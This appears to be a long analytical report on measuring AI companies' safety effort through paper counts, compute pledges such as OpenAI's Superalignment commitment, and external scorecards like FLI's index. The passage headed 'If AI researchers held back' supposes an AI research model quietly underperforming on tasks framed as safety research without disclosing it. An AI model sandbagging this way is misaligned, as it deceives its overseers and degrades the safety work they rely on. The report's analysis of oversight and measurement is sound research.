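*IAPS Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, a forum discussion of the Delaney study, shows how easily a search can miss papers. A reader who knew the field checked the study's data file and reported that about half of Google DeepMind's work on mechanistic interpretability was missing. One of the study's authors explained that they had searched preprint titles for keywords and followed links on company websites. Neither search found most of the missing papers. The authors decided not to add them because doing so for one company after a complaint would have made the comparison between companies less fair.

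The same discussion raised the question of what counts as a "paper". The study included Anthropic's "Circuit Updates" because Anthropic's website listed them as papers. The author accepted that Google DeepMind might use a stricter standard, but preferred to let each company decide what to call a paper. This rule is consistent, but it lets a company change its count by relabelling its web pages.

Finke's data had a similar gap. Readers of his post pointed out that many Anthropic safety posts appear only on a separate alignment blog, which his program had not searched. One reader listed 15 of them, a large number compared with the 86 Anthropic posts in his data. Finke agreed that he would need to produce a second version. The omission lowers the measured share of safety posts and could also distort its trend. If Anthropic's safety researchers moved more of their writing to the alignment blog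 over time, the share on the main site would fall even if they published as much as ever.

A second objection was that Google DeepMind publishes many scientific papers unrelated to its Gemini models, which makes safety look like a small part of its research. Finke asked whether filtering out those papers would solve the problem. The critic thought not, because companies rarely publish research that would help a competitor build a better model. On this view, the safety share of published work is a poor guide to the safety share of all work, which only internal data could show. Finke had expected companies to publish successful results eventually, perhaps after a six-month delay.

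The critic has the stronger argument about safety's share of published research. A count of safety papers is less vulnerable to this objection because unpublished capabilities research doesn't affect it, but the count still misses unpublished safety research.

Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* gives a rough idea of how much a company's count for a single year depends on who compiles it. Its lists of "some outputs" have 21 entries for Anthropic, 14 for Google DeepMind and 13 for OpenAI. FLI's 2025 figures for the same companies are 20, 9 and 9. The two sources nearly agree on Anthropic, but Arb's figure for Google DeepMind is more than 50% higher, even though Arb did not try to list everything.

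### When companies publish less

A company that tightens its publication rules lowers p in the equation, and to an outsider this looks just like a cut in safety research. There is some evidence that companies have done this. *Real-World Gaps* cites an April 2025 Financial Times report that Google DeepMind had slowed its research releases to keep a competitive edge. Finke writes that safety researchers he knows there report more difficulty getting resources or permission to publish. Stein-Perlman assumes that companies make their safety researchers publish less than they otherwise would.

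None of this quantifies the change. The most obvious measure is the fall in Google DeepMind's papers between 2023 and 2024, but *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* also found notable declines at Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and the University of Washington. Universities don't withhold papers to compete with OpenAI, so some of the apparent decline may be a fault in the data, for example if the publication database the study relied on is slow to add recent papers. The study also notes that Google DeepMind had changed from a pure research lab into the developer of Gemini, which would reduce publication even under the old rules.

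The rules probably affect some kinds of safety research more than others. Delaney and colleagues note that companies may have good reasons to keep some work private, such as to avoid telling attackers how a safeguard works. As models become more dangerous in the wrong hands, this will apply to more safety research, and a company could be spending more on it while publishing less. Companies may also be reluctant to publish work that makes them look bad. According to a reader's summary in the forum discussion, Delaney and colleagues' report gives the example of "model organisms", models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave so that they can study the problem. Evidence from such models could increase the pressure for regulation.

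Other research goes uncounted because of where it is published. OpenAI told FLI that its system cards, its name for model cards, now include new research and evaluations on whether people can monitor a model's written reasoning. FLI's list excludes model cards, so work reported only in them doesn't add to OpenAI's count, though the same work published as a separate paper would.

Changes in publication policy are most misleading for a crowding test when they coincide with changes in outside funding. Rapid progress in AI has led foundations to spend more on outside research, and the growing competition that comes with it gives companies a reason to publish less. If a company began releasing 70% of its safety papers instead of 80%, its count would fall by 12.5% with no change in effort. If this happened in the year that outside funding doubled, an analyst could easily mistake the fall for crowding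 out.

### Splitting papers and choosing labels

Companies have more reason to improve their paper counts than their headcounts, because outsiders already compare paper counts publicly. Stein-Perlman hoped that his list would encourage companies to publish more good safety research, and FLI's reviewers see the yearly counts when they grade each company. There is no public evidence that a company has tried to inflate its count, but doing so would be easy. If Anthropic had reported one of its 2025 projects in four papers instead of one, its count would have risen from 20 to 23, or 15%.

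Changing a paper's title could also change how it is counted. Finke's classifier used only titles, so it might count a paper called "Measuring long-horizon planning" as capabilities but count the same paper as safety if it were called "Measuring long-horizon planning risks". *Real-World Gaps* used abstracts as well as titles, which makes its count harder to change this way. It still relied on a language model for the final selection, and a different model or a new version of the same one might select different papers.

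A company can also choose which safety work to release. One of Finke's critics remarked that many companies are still good about publishing commercially useful safety research. Work that makes a chatbot more pleasant and reliable is better advertising than a study of how its safeguards fail. If a company moved money from publishable topics to unpublishable ones, its publication count would fall even if its safety budget stayed the same.

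The broader complaint is "safetywashing", presenting progress in capabilities as progress in safety. *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) compared dozens of models' scores on safety benchmarks, which are standard tests for models, with the same models' general ability. It found that many of the safety scores correlated strongly with ability. A company can improve such a score just by building a more capable model. A paper that reports the improvement may then be counted as safety research, although the company would have done the work anyway.

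A definition can let this happen without anyone intending to mislead. A later paper, *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, counts work on making AI systems functional and helpful, as well as harmless, as alignment. Every AI company wants its products to be functional and helpful. The paper found that company research increasingly concentrates on alignment and testing, and it attributes this partly to commercial incentives. A rising count under this definition may show that safety and product development have merged, with no increase in spending on work that companies would not otherwise need.

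### Better units than the paper

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* improves on a simple count by dividing each paper among its authors' institutions. If two of a paper's four authors work at OpenAI, the company is credited with half a paper. This lowers the count of company safety papers by a third, from 383 to 255, and stops a company from getting full credit for work that a university mostly did. The method doesn't adjust for the size of a project, since a paper by two OpenAI employees and a paper by thirty both count as one.

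Citations are a poor substitute for paper counts because they arrive late, they measure influence rather than cost, and a handful of papers can dominate the total. *Real-World Gaps* credits OpenAI with 17,709 citations but notes that a well-known OpenAI paper on training models with human feedback seems to be missing from its data. That paper had about 13,000 citations, so including it would have added 73% to OpenAI's citations but less than 2% to its author-weighted count of 64 papers.

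Expert judgement would be better in principle. Stein-Perlman planned to have safety researchers score every paper on his list, so that he could compare companies on quality as well as quantity. He dropped the plan, mainly because he expected it to be hard to find willing researchers. Even good scores would measure the value of the research rather than how much the company spent on it, since a brilliant paper may have cost very little.

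The most promising unit for estimating effort may be the number of company employees who sign at least one safety paper in a year. If ten employees finish a project and all sign every paper from it that year, they count as ten whether the project produces one paper or several.

| Unit | One paper | Same work in four papers |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 1 | 4 |
| Author-weighted papers | 1 | 4 |
| Signatures | 10 | 40 |
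| Different authors | 10 | 10 |

Only the number of different authors stays the same when a company splits its work into more papers. It also gives a thirty-person project more weight than a two-person one. But a company could still inflate it by adding names to papers, and stricter publication rules would still lower it. Because it counts only staff who publish, it excludes the engineers who don't and all the computing the research used.

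### How far to trust a publication count

A publication count tracks a company's safety effort only while the company's publication rules, its choice of venues and the counter's selection of papers stay the same, and all three have changed since 2023. The noise in the count is large compared with any plausible response to outside funding. Anthropic's 2023 figure was revised by five items, a quarter of what FLI lists for the company in 2025. A 5% cut in effort would remove about one paper, and the drop would probably show up a year late. A company can game the count with little more than a few extra titles, and papers written with outside researchers can raise it when the company's effort hasn't changed.

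Some of this noise is avoidable. Because old papers remain available, one team could recount all years together, using a fixed search and a written rule for what counts as safety, and publish the full list of items with the totals. Any later correction would then apply to every year. This would remove errors from partly updated tables and changes in who compiles the counts, but it would still miss research that companies never released.

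## Compute pledges and compute shares

A record of the computing power, or compute, that a company uses for safety would include unpublished research, which paper counts miss, and work that AI systems do in place of staff, which headcounts miss, because both run on the company's chips. Outsiders have no such record. The best-known figure comes from July 2023, when OpenAI pledged 20% of a certain stock of compute to research on controlling future AI systems. More than three years later, OpenAI and its critics still disagree about what the company promised.

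### What a share has to specify

OpenAI reported in September 2026 that it had 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, where an agent is an AI system that carries out long tasks by itself (Constantin, 2026, *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*). If an agent's workday were worth as much as a person's, people would do 24% of the work (one workday in 4.1), and a headcount would miss the rest. The figure covers the whole company, and its safety teams may use agents more or less than other teams do.

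Compute is also scarce inside these companies. A chip running a safety experiment can't train the next product at the same time, so giving a safety team more compute, unlike giving someone a new job title, leaves less for product development.

A compute share is the fraction of a company's computing that goes to safety:

compute share = computing used for safety ÷ total computing, over a stated period

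Calculating the share of a company's computing that goes to safety requires a list of the activities that count as safety. The share can be taken of all the company's computing or only of the part it uses for research. Suppose a company uses 60 units to answer customers and 40 for research, including 4 for safety. Its safety share is 4% of all computing and 10% of research computing. The unit also matters, because an old chip does less work in an hour than a new one. The period has to be short enough for someone to check the figure while people still remember it, and that person needs access to the company's records.

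An analyst testing for crowding needs the amount spent on safety, and would have to multiply the share by the company's total spending on computing to get it.

### What OpenAI promised

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* announced a new team under Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. OpenAI said it was committing "20% of the compute we’ve secured to date over the next four years" to superintelligence alignment, which means ensuring that AI systems much smarter than people follow human intent. OpenAI planned to build an automated researcher about as capable as a human one and run it on vast amounts of compute, so the team needed chips at least as much as staff.

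OpenAI called the Superalignment team its "chief basic research bet" but expected many other teams to contribute. It also said the team's work was in addition to its existing work on making current models such as ChatGPT safer.

OpenAI's announcement did not say how much compute its alignment work already used. AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023) quotes Leike's comment that "20% of compute is not a small amount", and adds that most of the earlier alignment team had joined the new one. That earlier team must have used some compute already, and without knowing how much, nobody could say how much of the 20% would be new.

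The South China Morning Post left out the words "to date" when it reported the pledge, so its readers could have taken the pledge to include everything OpenAI would secure over the following four years, which would make it much larger. Let C be the amount of computing that OpenAI could do in one year with what it had secured by July 2023. Suppose, for illustration, that the company's yearly use starts at C and then triples each year, to 3C, 9C and 27C. The table gives safety's share of the computing in use each year under four readings of the pledge.

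| Reading | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Four-year total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth of all computing in use | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 8C |
| A fifth of C every year | 20% | 6.7% | 2.2% | 0.7% | 0.8C |
| A fifth of C in all, spread evenly | 5% | 1.7% | 0.6% | 0.2% | 0.2C |
| A fifth of C in all, mostly in year 4 | 1% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% | 0.2C |

The largest total is 40 times the smallest. OpenAI's pledge cannot mean a fifth of all computing in use, because it refers only to the computing the company had in July 2023, but it could have any of the other three meanings. If OpenAI spread a fifth of C evenly over the four years, it could keep its promise with 0.5% of the computing it used in that time.

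Even the team did not know what the promise meant. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites a person familiar with the team's work who said that the company never set clear metrics. The promise could have meant 20% each year, 5% each year, or 1% or 2% a year for three years with most of the compute in the fourth.

### What the team received

About half a dozen people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never received anything close to 20%. Researchers could ask for extra "flex" computing between OpenAI's quarterly reviews of its computing budget, but the company's leaders routinely turned down the team's requests. The team published experiments in December 2023 in which a less powerful model controlled a more powerful one, but one source said the lack of computing held back its more ambitious ideas.

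All of these people spoke anonymously. Some feared losing their jobs and others their shares in OpenAI, because former employees had signed agreements not to criticise the company. They were also close to the team that had lost out. But Leike said much the same under his own name after he resigned, writing that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

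Kahn's sources disagreed about when the team's computing shortage began. Five said it grew worse after November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, and then reinstated him. Sutskever had voted for the firing, and the team lost him as the one member with enough influence to argue for its allocation. Another source said the team had been short of computing from the start. If the majority are right, a boardroom dispute cut a safety team's resources within months. An analyst who compared those resources with outside funding over the same winter could easily have mistaken the cut for crowding out.

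Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members. Rosie Campbell, who worked on another OpenAI safety team, gave a later date when she testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. According to the Piedmont Exedra, she said staff learned at the end of 2024 that OpenAI would close both teams. Kahn reported the closure within days, so May is much more likely to be right. A quarterly series based on Campbell's recollection would show the drop two quarters late.

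The New Yorker reported in April 2026 that the team had received between 1% and 2% of OpenAI's computing. That is well below the 5% it would have received in the first year if OpenAI had spread the pledged computing evenly over the four years. The low share is also consistent with a plan to deliver most of the computing in the fourth year. The rejected flex requests make such a plan seem unlikely, but the four years don't end until July 2027.

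### OpenAI's account

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied to Leike publicly in May 2024. They agreed that the company had to keep raising its safety work to match the stakes of each new model, and described an approach based on rigorous testing of models in development. If testing counts as safety work, the company's safety compute could have been rising even while the Superalignment team did not get enough.

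OpenAI made this argument more directly two months later, after five US senators asked in a letter dated 22 July 2024 whether it would honour its pledge (Office of Senator Brian Schatz, 2024). OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied that the commitment was "always intended to apply to safety efforts happening across our company" and that OpenAI continued to uphold it. Altman posted a similar statement, which NDTV reproduced, but the wording changed each time.

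| Who and when | What the computing was for | 20% of what | Over what period |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July 2023 | superintelligence alignment | computing secured to date | the next four years |
| Senators, July 2024 | research on AI safety | OpenAI's computing resources | not stated |
| Kwon, July 2024 | AI safety across the company | computing OpenAI had secured | several years |
| Altman, August 2024 | safety efforts across the company | "the computing resources" | not stated |

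The original announcement partly supports OpenAI's account. OpenAI said in it that many teams would contribute, so it never promised the full 20% to the Superalignment team. But it also said the compute was for superintelligence alignment, and it treated the safety of current models as separate work. If OpenAI now counts content filters for ChatGPT towards the 20%, the promise has become much easier to keep.

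The senators had asked for the actual percentage only if OpenAI did not plan to honour the pledge. OpenAI said it planned to, so it could answer without giving a figure.

A trial can force people to answer under oath, and the Musk lawsuit produced Kolter's figure of about 200 safety staff, but it seems to have produced no comparable figure for computing. According to the Piedmont Exedra, when OpenAI's side asked Campbell whether developing AI required massive amounts of computing, she agreed that commercial products did but said it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". The jury rejected Musk's suit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*).

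Both accounts could be true. OpenAI may have given one team far too little compute and still have used, or be on course to use, a fifth of its 2023 compute stock for safety, broadly defined. After three years of growth, that stock is probably small compared with what the company uses now.

### What might count as safety compute

At least five kinds of computing could arguably count toward safety's share of compute, and each can grow without anyone deciding to do more for safety.

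| Use | What the computing does | What makes it grow anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments | trains and probes models to study how they misbehave | larger models, which make each experiment dearer |
| Evaluations | tests models for dangerous abilities | more frequent releases and longer tests |
| Safety training | teaches a model to refuse harmful requests | longer training runs |
| Live classifiers | screen users' messages and the model's answers | more users |
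| Monitoring of internal agents | reviews what the company's own agents do | more agents |

Compute used for safety training is the hardest to separate out. A single training run may reward a model for writing good code and for refusing to write malware. If 10% of the examples concern refusals, the company could reasonably count 10% of the run's compute as safety compute. It could also count all of it, arguing that every example teaches the model to do what people want.

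Live classifiers are easier to measure, but counting them can hide a cut in research. Suppose a company uses 3 units of computing for safety experiments and 2 for classifiers. The next year its users triple, so the classifiers need 6 units, and the company cuts experiments to 2. Its safety computing has risen by 60%, from 5 units to 8, while its experiments have shrunk by a third. If the company cut experiments because a foundation had started paying for similar ones, the total would wrongly suggest crowding in.

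Monitoring grows with the number of agents, and it can also jump when a company changes its rules. For example, a company that has been monitoring the agents its staff use might also start monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns by trial and reward.

If monitoring uses 2% as much compute as the runs it covers, and the newly covered runs use 30 units, extending monitoring to them adds 0.6 units of safety compute. For a company that had been using 5 units for safety, that is a 12% rise in one season.

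The cause of that rise would be hard to establish, because a yearly total can't separate the possible explanations. If one of the company's agents had recently caused an accident, the company would have had enough reason to extend its monitoring regardless of what outsiders did. But outside researchers might also have pointed out the gap. If foundations or governments funded their work, and that work prompted the extension, some of the added computing would be crowding in.

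### If AI researchers held back

Compute is an input to research, and the same amount can produce very different amounts of work. For example, an AI model that does research might do worse work on safety tasks than on other tasks of the same difficulty, without disclosing it. It might complete 16% of a set of coding tasks when the company presents them as capabilities research, but only 10% when the company presents the same tasks as safety research.

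With the safety framing, the model then fails to complete 6 of every 16 items it would otherwise have completed, or 37.5%. If output rises in proportion to computing, a company would need 1.6 times as much computing to get the same result. If it spent $50 million on AI systems that do safety research, and the gap applied to all of that work, it would get what about $31 million would have bought from the same model without the gap.

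The gap might affect only some kinds of safety research. A company would then lose anywhere from very little to nearly the full 37.5%, depending on what share of its projects were of those kinds.

The gap could also differ between models, which would make years harder to compare. A company that switched models might get more or less safety research from each unit of computing, and might not notice without testing for it. The switch would not affect a response measured in dollars, because the company would still pay for the computing. But if the company bought extra computing to make up for lost research, its measured safety effort would rise even though it did no more research.

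### A third of the budget

Some researchers prefer a target for the whole research budget, including salaries as well as computing. *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*, a 2023 paper by Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other scientists, called on major technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. This target goes much further than OpenAI's pledge because it grows with a company's budget, whereas OpenAI pledged a fixed amount, a fifth of the computing it had secured by July 2023.

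A target of this kind gives companies a strong reason to broaden what they count as safety. Suppose a company spends $300 million of its $3 billion research budget, or 10%, on safety. If it also starts counting $700 million of existing work on making its chatbot follow instructions, the safety share rises to a third without any new research.

If a regulator enforced the target, a company that would rather spend less than a third would spend exactly a third, whatever outsiders did. Its response r would be zero unless outside research changed its total research budget. Crowding out would remain possible only at companies already spending more than the rule required.

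No frontier company appears to have adopted the one-third target or to have published an audited compute share.

### How someone could audit a share

The figures needed for an audit very likely exist. OpenAI could not have reviewed its teams' computing every quarter without some record of who was getting how much, and the software that assigns work to chips normally logs each job. An auditor could proceed in four steps:

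1. The company writes down what counts as safety and labels every computing job by that rule.
2. The auditor adds up the labelled jobs and compares the total with bills from cloud providers and records from the company's own data centres, so that the company can't shrink the denominator by leaving jobs out.
3. The auditor draws chip-hours at random, looks up the jobs they belonged to and checks the labels.
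4. The company publishes the total for each kind of safety computing, with the rule.

The random check can catch careless or dishonest labelling, but it would be too imprecise to replace the full record. With a sample of 400 chip-hours and a true share of 5%, the estimate would usually fall between about 3% and 7%.

Companies would worry about revealing their plans, since a list of compute jobs shows what they are training. The auditor could keep the list confidential and publish only the totals.

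### What a compute share could reveal

At a company where agents do much of the research, an audited figure for the computing used in safety experiments alone would track safety effort better than headcount does. A single figure for all safety computing would be much worse, because changes in the number of users could cause most of the changes in it. Dividing classifier computing by the number of messages screened, and monitoring computing by the number of agent-hours monitored, would remove much of that noise.

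Without an audit, a company could easily game a compute pledge. It could relabel training runs as safety work, give safety teams its oldest chips while counting chip-hours instead of operations, or leave most of a multi-year pledge to the final year. An audit would make relabelling harder, but auditors could not determine how much of a training run counts as safety when the run also serves other purposes.

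The main advantage of this proxy is speed. A company that reviews its computing allocation every quarter could respond to outside research within months, well before the response appeared in papers or staff numbers. But the published figure would have to be precise. Suppose a company spends $10 billion a year on computing and reports a safety share of 5%, rounded to the nearest whole per cent. The true amount could be between $450 million and $550 million. If r were −0.5, last year's growth in Coefficient Giving's technical grants would have cut safety spending by about $55 million across all the companies. Even if the whole cut fell on this one company, its reported share could still be 5%.

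Grants to outside researchers can also contaminate a company's safety computing figures. These researchers often run experiments on the company's models, and therefore on chips the company owns or rents. If a foundation gives a university group $5 million to pay for this computing, and the company labels jobs by purpose, the grant raises the company's measured safety computing even though the company paid for none of it. Labelling jobs by who pays for them would prevent this.

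## External scorecards

Several organisations publish scorecards that rate AI companies on safety, which outsiders can use without seeing a company's staff list, unpublished papers or computing records. The best known is the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, which gives each company one overall score. Very little of that score depends on how much safety research a company does, which limits its use in a test for crowding even though new scores come out regularly.

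### How a company gets its score

FLI's staff first choose what to grade. The July 2026 edition has 37 indicators in six domains and covers nine companies. The staff then collect evidence on each indicator, mostly from documents the companies have published, but also from press reports and the results of outside tests. They add the companies' answers to FLI's voluntary 35-question survey.

The evidence goes to a panel of outside experts, which had seven members for this edition. Each reviewer gives every company a letter grade, from A+ (4.3 points) to F (0 points), in the domains they know about. Reviewers don't grade indicators individually, and they decide for themselves how much each one matters. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) averages the grades within each domain, then averages the six domains to get the overall score. It keeps the individual grades confidential. For the December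 2025 edition, FLI gave reviewers only ten days with about 70 pages of evidence on eight companies.

Reviewers choose their own weights, so nobody outside the panel knows how much any indicator counts. If reviewers weighted all the indicators in a domain equally, the July 2026 weights would be as follows.

| Domain | Indicators | Share of the overall score, each | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | 6 | 2.8% | tests for dangerous abilities |
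| Current Harms | 9 | 1.9% | scores on safety benchmarks |
| Safety Frameworks | 4 | 4.2% | how a company sets risk thresholds |
| Existential Safety | 4 | 4.2% | published safety research |
| Governance & Accountability | 4 | 4.2% | quality of the whistleblowing policy |
| Information Sharing | 10 | 1.7% | answering FLI's survey |

Only two of the 37 indicators deal directly with research investment, and both are in Existential Safety. One tracks the safety research a company publishes. The other tracks its support for outside researchers through mentoring, grants and access to models, so it can rise or fall with outside research. Each makes up a quarter of one domain out of six, or 1/24 of the total. A company that improved by a full grade point on published research, say from C to B, would gain about 0.04 points overall. If every reviewer gave that indicator half the domain's weight, the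 gain would be about 0.08.

Three of the four Governance indicators are about whistleblowing, and together they make up 12.5% of the score, three times as much as published research. Two more indicators measure cooperation with FLI. One is whether a company answered the survey, and the other is whether it endorsed FLI's October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. Together these two make up 3.3% of the score, nearly as much as published research.

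Even the 4.2% figure for research may be too high, because the grading scale reviewers receive for Existential Safety mostly describes plans. An A requires a comprehensive strategy with quantitative safeguards, while a D means a weak strategy with vague plans for keeping AI under control. A company that doubled its research staff but published no such strategy could easily stay at a D.

### What moved between December 2025 and July 2026

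The table shows the scores of five companies in the two most recent editions, with their grades in the only domain that covers research.

| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 | Change | Existential Safety grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | −0.01 | D, then D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | −0.03 | D, then D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | −0.07 | D, then D |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | +0.22 | F, then F |
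| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | −0.52 | F, then F |

Meta and xAI had the largest changes, but their Existential Safety grades stayed the same. With equal weights, published research alone would have had to improve by more than five grade points to produce Meta's gain, and worsen by more than twelve to produce xAI's loss, on a scale that spans only 4.3 points.

Anthropic's overall score was almost unchanged even though its grades changed in all six domains, rising in four and falling in two. The largest drop was in Risk Assessment, from B to C+. An analyst who saw only the overall score would miss these changes.

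Letter grades can mislead in the opposite way. OpenAI's overall grade fell from C+ to C because its score fell by 0.03, crossing the boundary at 2.30. Google DeepMind's score fell by more than twice as much, but its grade stayed at C.

Two of the eight reviewers also left between the editions, and one joined. If the two who left had graded a company half a point higher than their colleagues in every domain, and the newcomer agreed with those who stayed, the company's score would fall by 0.125 without any change in its behaviour. That is three times the effect of a full grade point on published research. FLI also added two indicators to Current Harms, one on how companies respond to serious incidents and one on military use of their AI.

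Meta also began answering the survey, and its largest gain was in Information Sharing, where it rose from D− to D+. xAI stopped answering and fell by a full letter in both Information Sharing and Governance. Those two domains account for about three-quarters of the overall fall in xAI's letter grades. Both depend heavily on the survey, since 16 of its questions are about whistleblowing and answering the survey is an indicator. The missing answers probably don't explain the whole drop, because FLI reused xAI's earlier answers when it rated the company's whistleblowing policy.

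### Four editions, four different tests

The first edition of the Future of Life Institute's index, *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024), had 42 indicators, including one on carbon offsets. The second edition, in July 2025, had 33. The number of reviewers has changed with every edition.

| | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.13 | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 |
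| OpenAI | 1.32 | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.55 | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| Meta | 0.65 | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| xAI | 0.75 | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | 1.11 | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| DeepSeek | – | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.47 |
| Indicators | 42 | 33 | 35 | 37 |
| Reviewers | 7 | 6 | 8 | 7 |

DeepSeek's scores give a rough idea of the noise. They rose by 0.65 in five months and then fell by 0.55 in the next seven. FLI first gave reviewers an explanation of Chinese AI regulation in the December 2025 edition. Z.ai's score also jumped then, so the change in method probably raised both. It doesn't account for DeepSeek's later fall, since FLI kept the explanation in July 2026. DeepSeek publishes little about its safety work, which leaves a lot to each reviewer's judgement. Scores for the three leading companies have been much steadier over the last two editions.

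The standard may also be rising. In the 2024 grading scale, a B in Risk Assessment required state-of-the-art testing. If reviewers apply that rule literally, a company that repeats last year's tests will get a lower grade once other companies have developed better ones, even though it is doing as much as before.

Comparisons within one edition are more reliable, because the same panel grades every company on the same indicators. Anthropic has come first in all four editions. The Existential Safety domain is the best candidate for comparisons over time, because it has kept the same four indicators since July 2025. OpenAI's grade in that domain rose from F to D and then to D+ over three editions from the Future of Life Institute (FLI). But FLI's count of OpenAI's safety papers fell in 2025, so the better grades probably reflect the company's stated plans and monitoring rather than more research.

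FLI could produce a better series from data it already has. Four reviewers (David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj, Sneha Revanur and Stuart Russell) have served on every panel. Averaging only their grades, in the domains they graded every time, would remove the effect of changes in panel membership. FLI could publish those averages without revealing any individual's grades.

### What FLI claims for the index

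The Future of Life Institute (FLI) acknowledges that companies control what they disclose, so reviewers often can't tell poor safety practice from poor disclosure. It also acknowledges that it can't verify individual companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. FLI doesn't try to grade how much companies invest in protecting their models from theft, because they rarely publish that information. They rarely publish their research budgets either.

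Some of the evidence comes from third parties rather than the companies. Under support for outside research, FLI lists a Google DeepMind fund that distributes $5 million to $15 million a year, but it links to a third-party website as the source. The top of that range is three times the bottom, so the figure is too uncertain to use in estimating r.

*FLI AI Safety Index* (Future of Life Institute, 2025), a two-page summary of the index's second edition, argues that competition can push companies to put profit ahead of safety, and presents regular public reviews as a way to improve their incentives. The press release *Google DeepMind falls behind OpenAI in latest safety review* (Hardin, 2025) shows how this reputational pressure is supposed to work, since its title names the company that fell behind. The index was not meant to measure safety spending.

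That purpose also influenced the choice of indicators. For the first edition, FLI chose practices where the available evidence showed meaningful differences between companies. This makes sense for a ranking, but a crowding test requires data on how each company changes over time. If outside research led every company to cut the same kind of work by a tenth, the ranking could stay the same.

The panel's views also matter. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that FLI has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic AI risk and that several reviewers share its concerns. Mistral, which came last in July 2026, told Axios that the method penalises companies that release their models openly. A consistently strict panel would do little harm to a crowding test, but this panel's membership keeps changing, so its strictness may change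 too.

### Other raters, other rankings

SaferAI, a French nonprofit, rates companies' safety frameworks, which set out how they will manage risk. According to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025), SaferAI used 65 criteria, giving 0% for a principle that a framework didn't mention and 100% for exemplary measures. The ratings came out on the same day as FLI's July 2025 edition, so the two make a good comparison.

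| Company | FLI score | FLI rank | SaferAI score | SaferAI rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 1 | 35% | 1 |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2 | 33% | 2 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 3 | 20% | 4 |
| xAI | 1.23 | 4 | 18% | 5 |
| Meta | 1.06 | 5 | 22% | 3 |

The two raters agree about the top two companies, but Meta is third on one list and last on the other. SaferAI gave Anthropic and Google DeepMind lower scores than in its first ratings, in October 2024, while FLI's scores for both companies rose between December 2024 and July 2025. An analyst could therefore conclude that both companies had become more careful or less careful, depending on the scorecard.

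Stanford University's Foundation Model Transparency Index grades how much developers disclose about their models, including the data they train on. Stanford (2025) reports that the average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, but the criteria changed between the two editions and four companies were new to the index. Meta's score fell from 60 to 31, while its FLI score rose from 0.65 to 1.10 over roughly the same period.

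How a company releases its models can also affect its rank. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) found that the five developers that let anyone download their models outscored the other eight in every domain. In FLI's July 2026 edition, the four companies that FLI credits with giving researchers access this way (Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral) all finished in the bottom five. An analyst can't infer from either result how much those companies spend on safety.

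Stein-Perlman's AI Lab Watch is closest in subject to company safety effort, but it was last updated in September 2025, so it can't show a response to the large increase in outside funding in 2026.

These scorecards also share material. FLI takes its Safety Frameworks indicators and evidence from SaferAI, and its list of research papers originated with AI Lab Watch. In 2024, FLI also included Stanford's index as an indicator. When the scorecards agree, their agreement may just reflect shared evidence.

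Agencies that rate companies on environmental and social performance have a similar problem. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six agencies and found that most of their disagreement came from measuring the same things differently, while differences in weighting mattered least. It also found that an agency's overall opinion of a company influenced the scores it gave on specific topics. If the same is true of AI scorecards, agreeing on common weights would do little to reduce disagreement, and a reviewer who admires Anthropic might grade its research generously without noticing.

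### Do companies change when someone grades them?

*How Firms Respond to Being Rated* (Chatterji and Toffel, 2010) found that, among several hundred companies, those with poor environmental ratings later improved more than others, especially where improvement was cheap. Chatterji and Toffel could show this because they had data on the companies' toxic emissions, a measure of performance separate from the ratings. Nobody has a comparable measure of AI safety effort, so a better grade might mean more safety work or only better paperwork.

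The July 2025 edition of FLI's scorecard lists ways companies can raise future scores "with relatively modest effort". It advises Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta to publish their full whistleblowing policies. Some of the other advice on the list would take more than modest effort, such as advising OpenAI to rebuild its lost safety capacity and Meta to invest significantly more in technical safety research.

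A company that follows only the advice that is cheap to follow can raise its score while doing less research. Suppose it starts answering the survey and goes from F to A on the survey indicator, which adds 0.07. It also publishes a good whistleblowing policy and goes from F to B on two of the Governance indicators, which adds 0.25. Meanwhile, it cuts its safety research and drops from B to D on that indicator, which subtracts 0.08. With equal weights, its overall score rises by about 0.23, slightly more than Meta's gain in July 2026.

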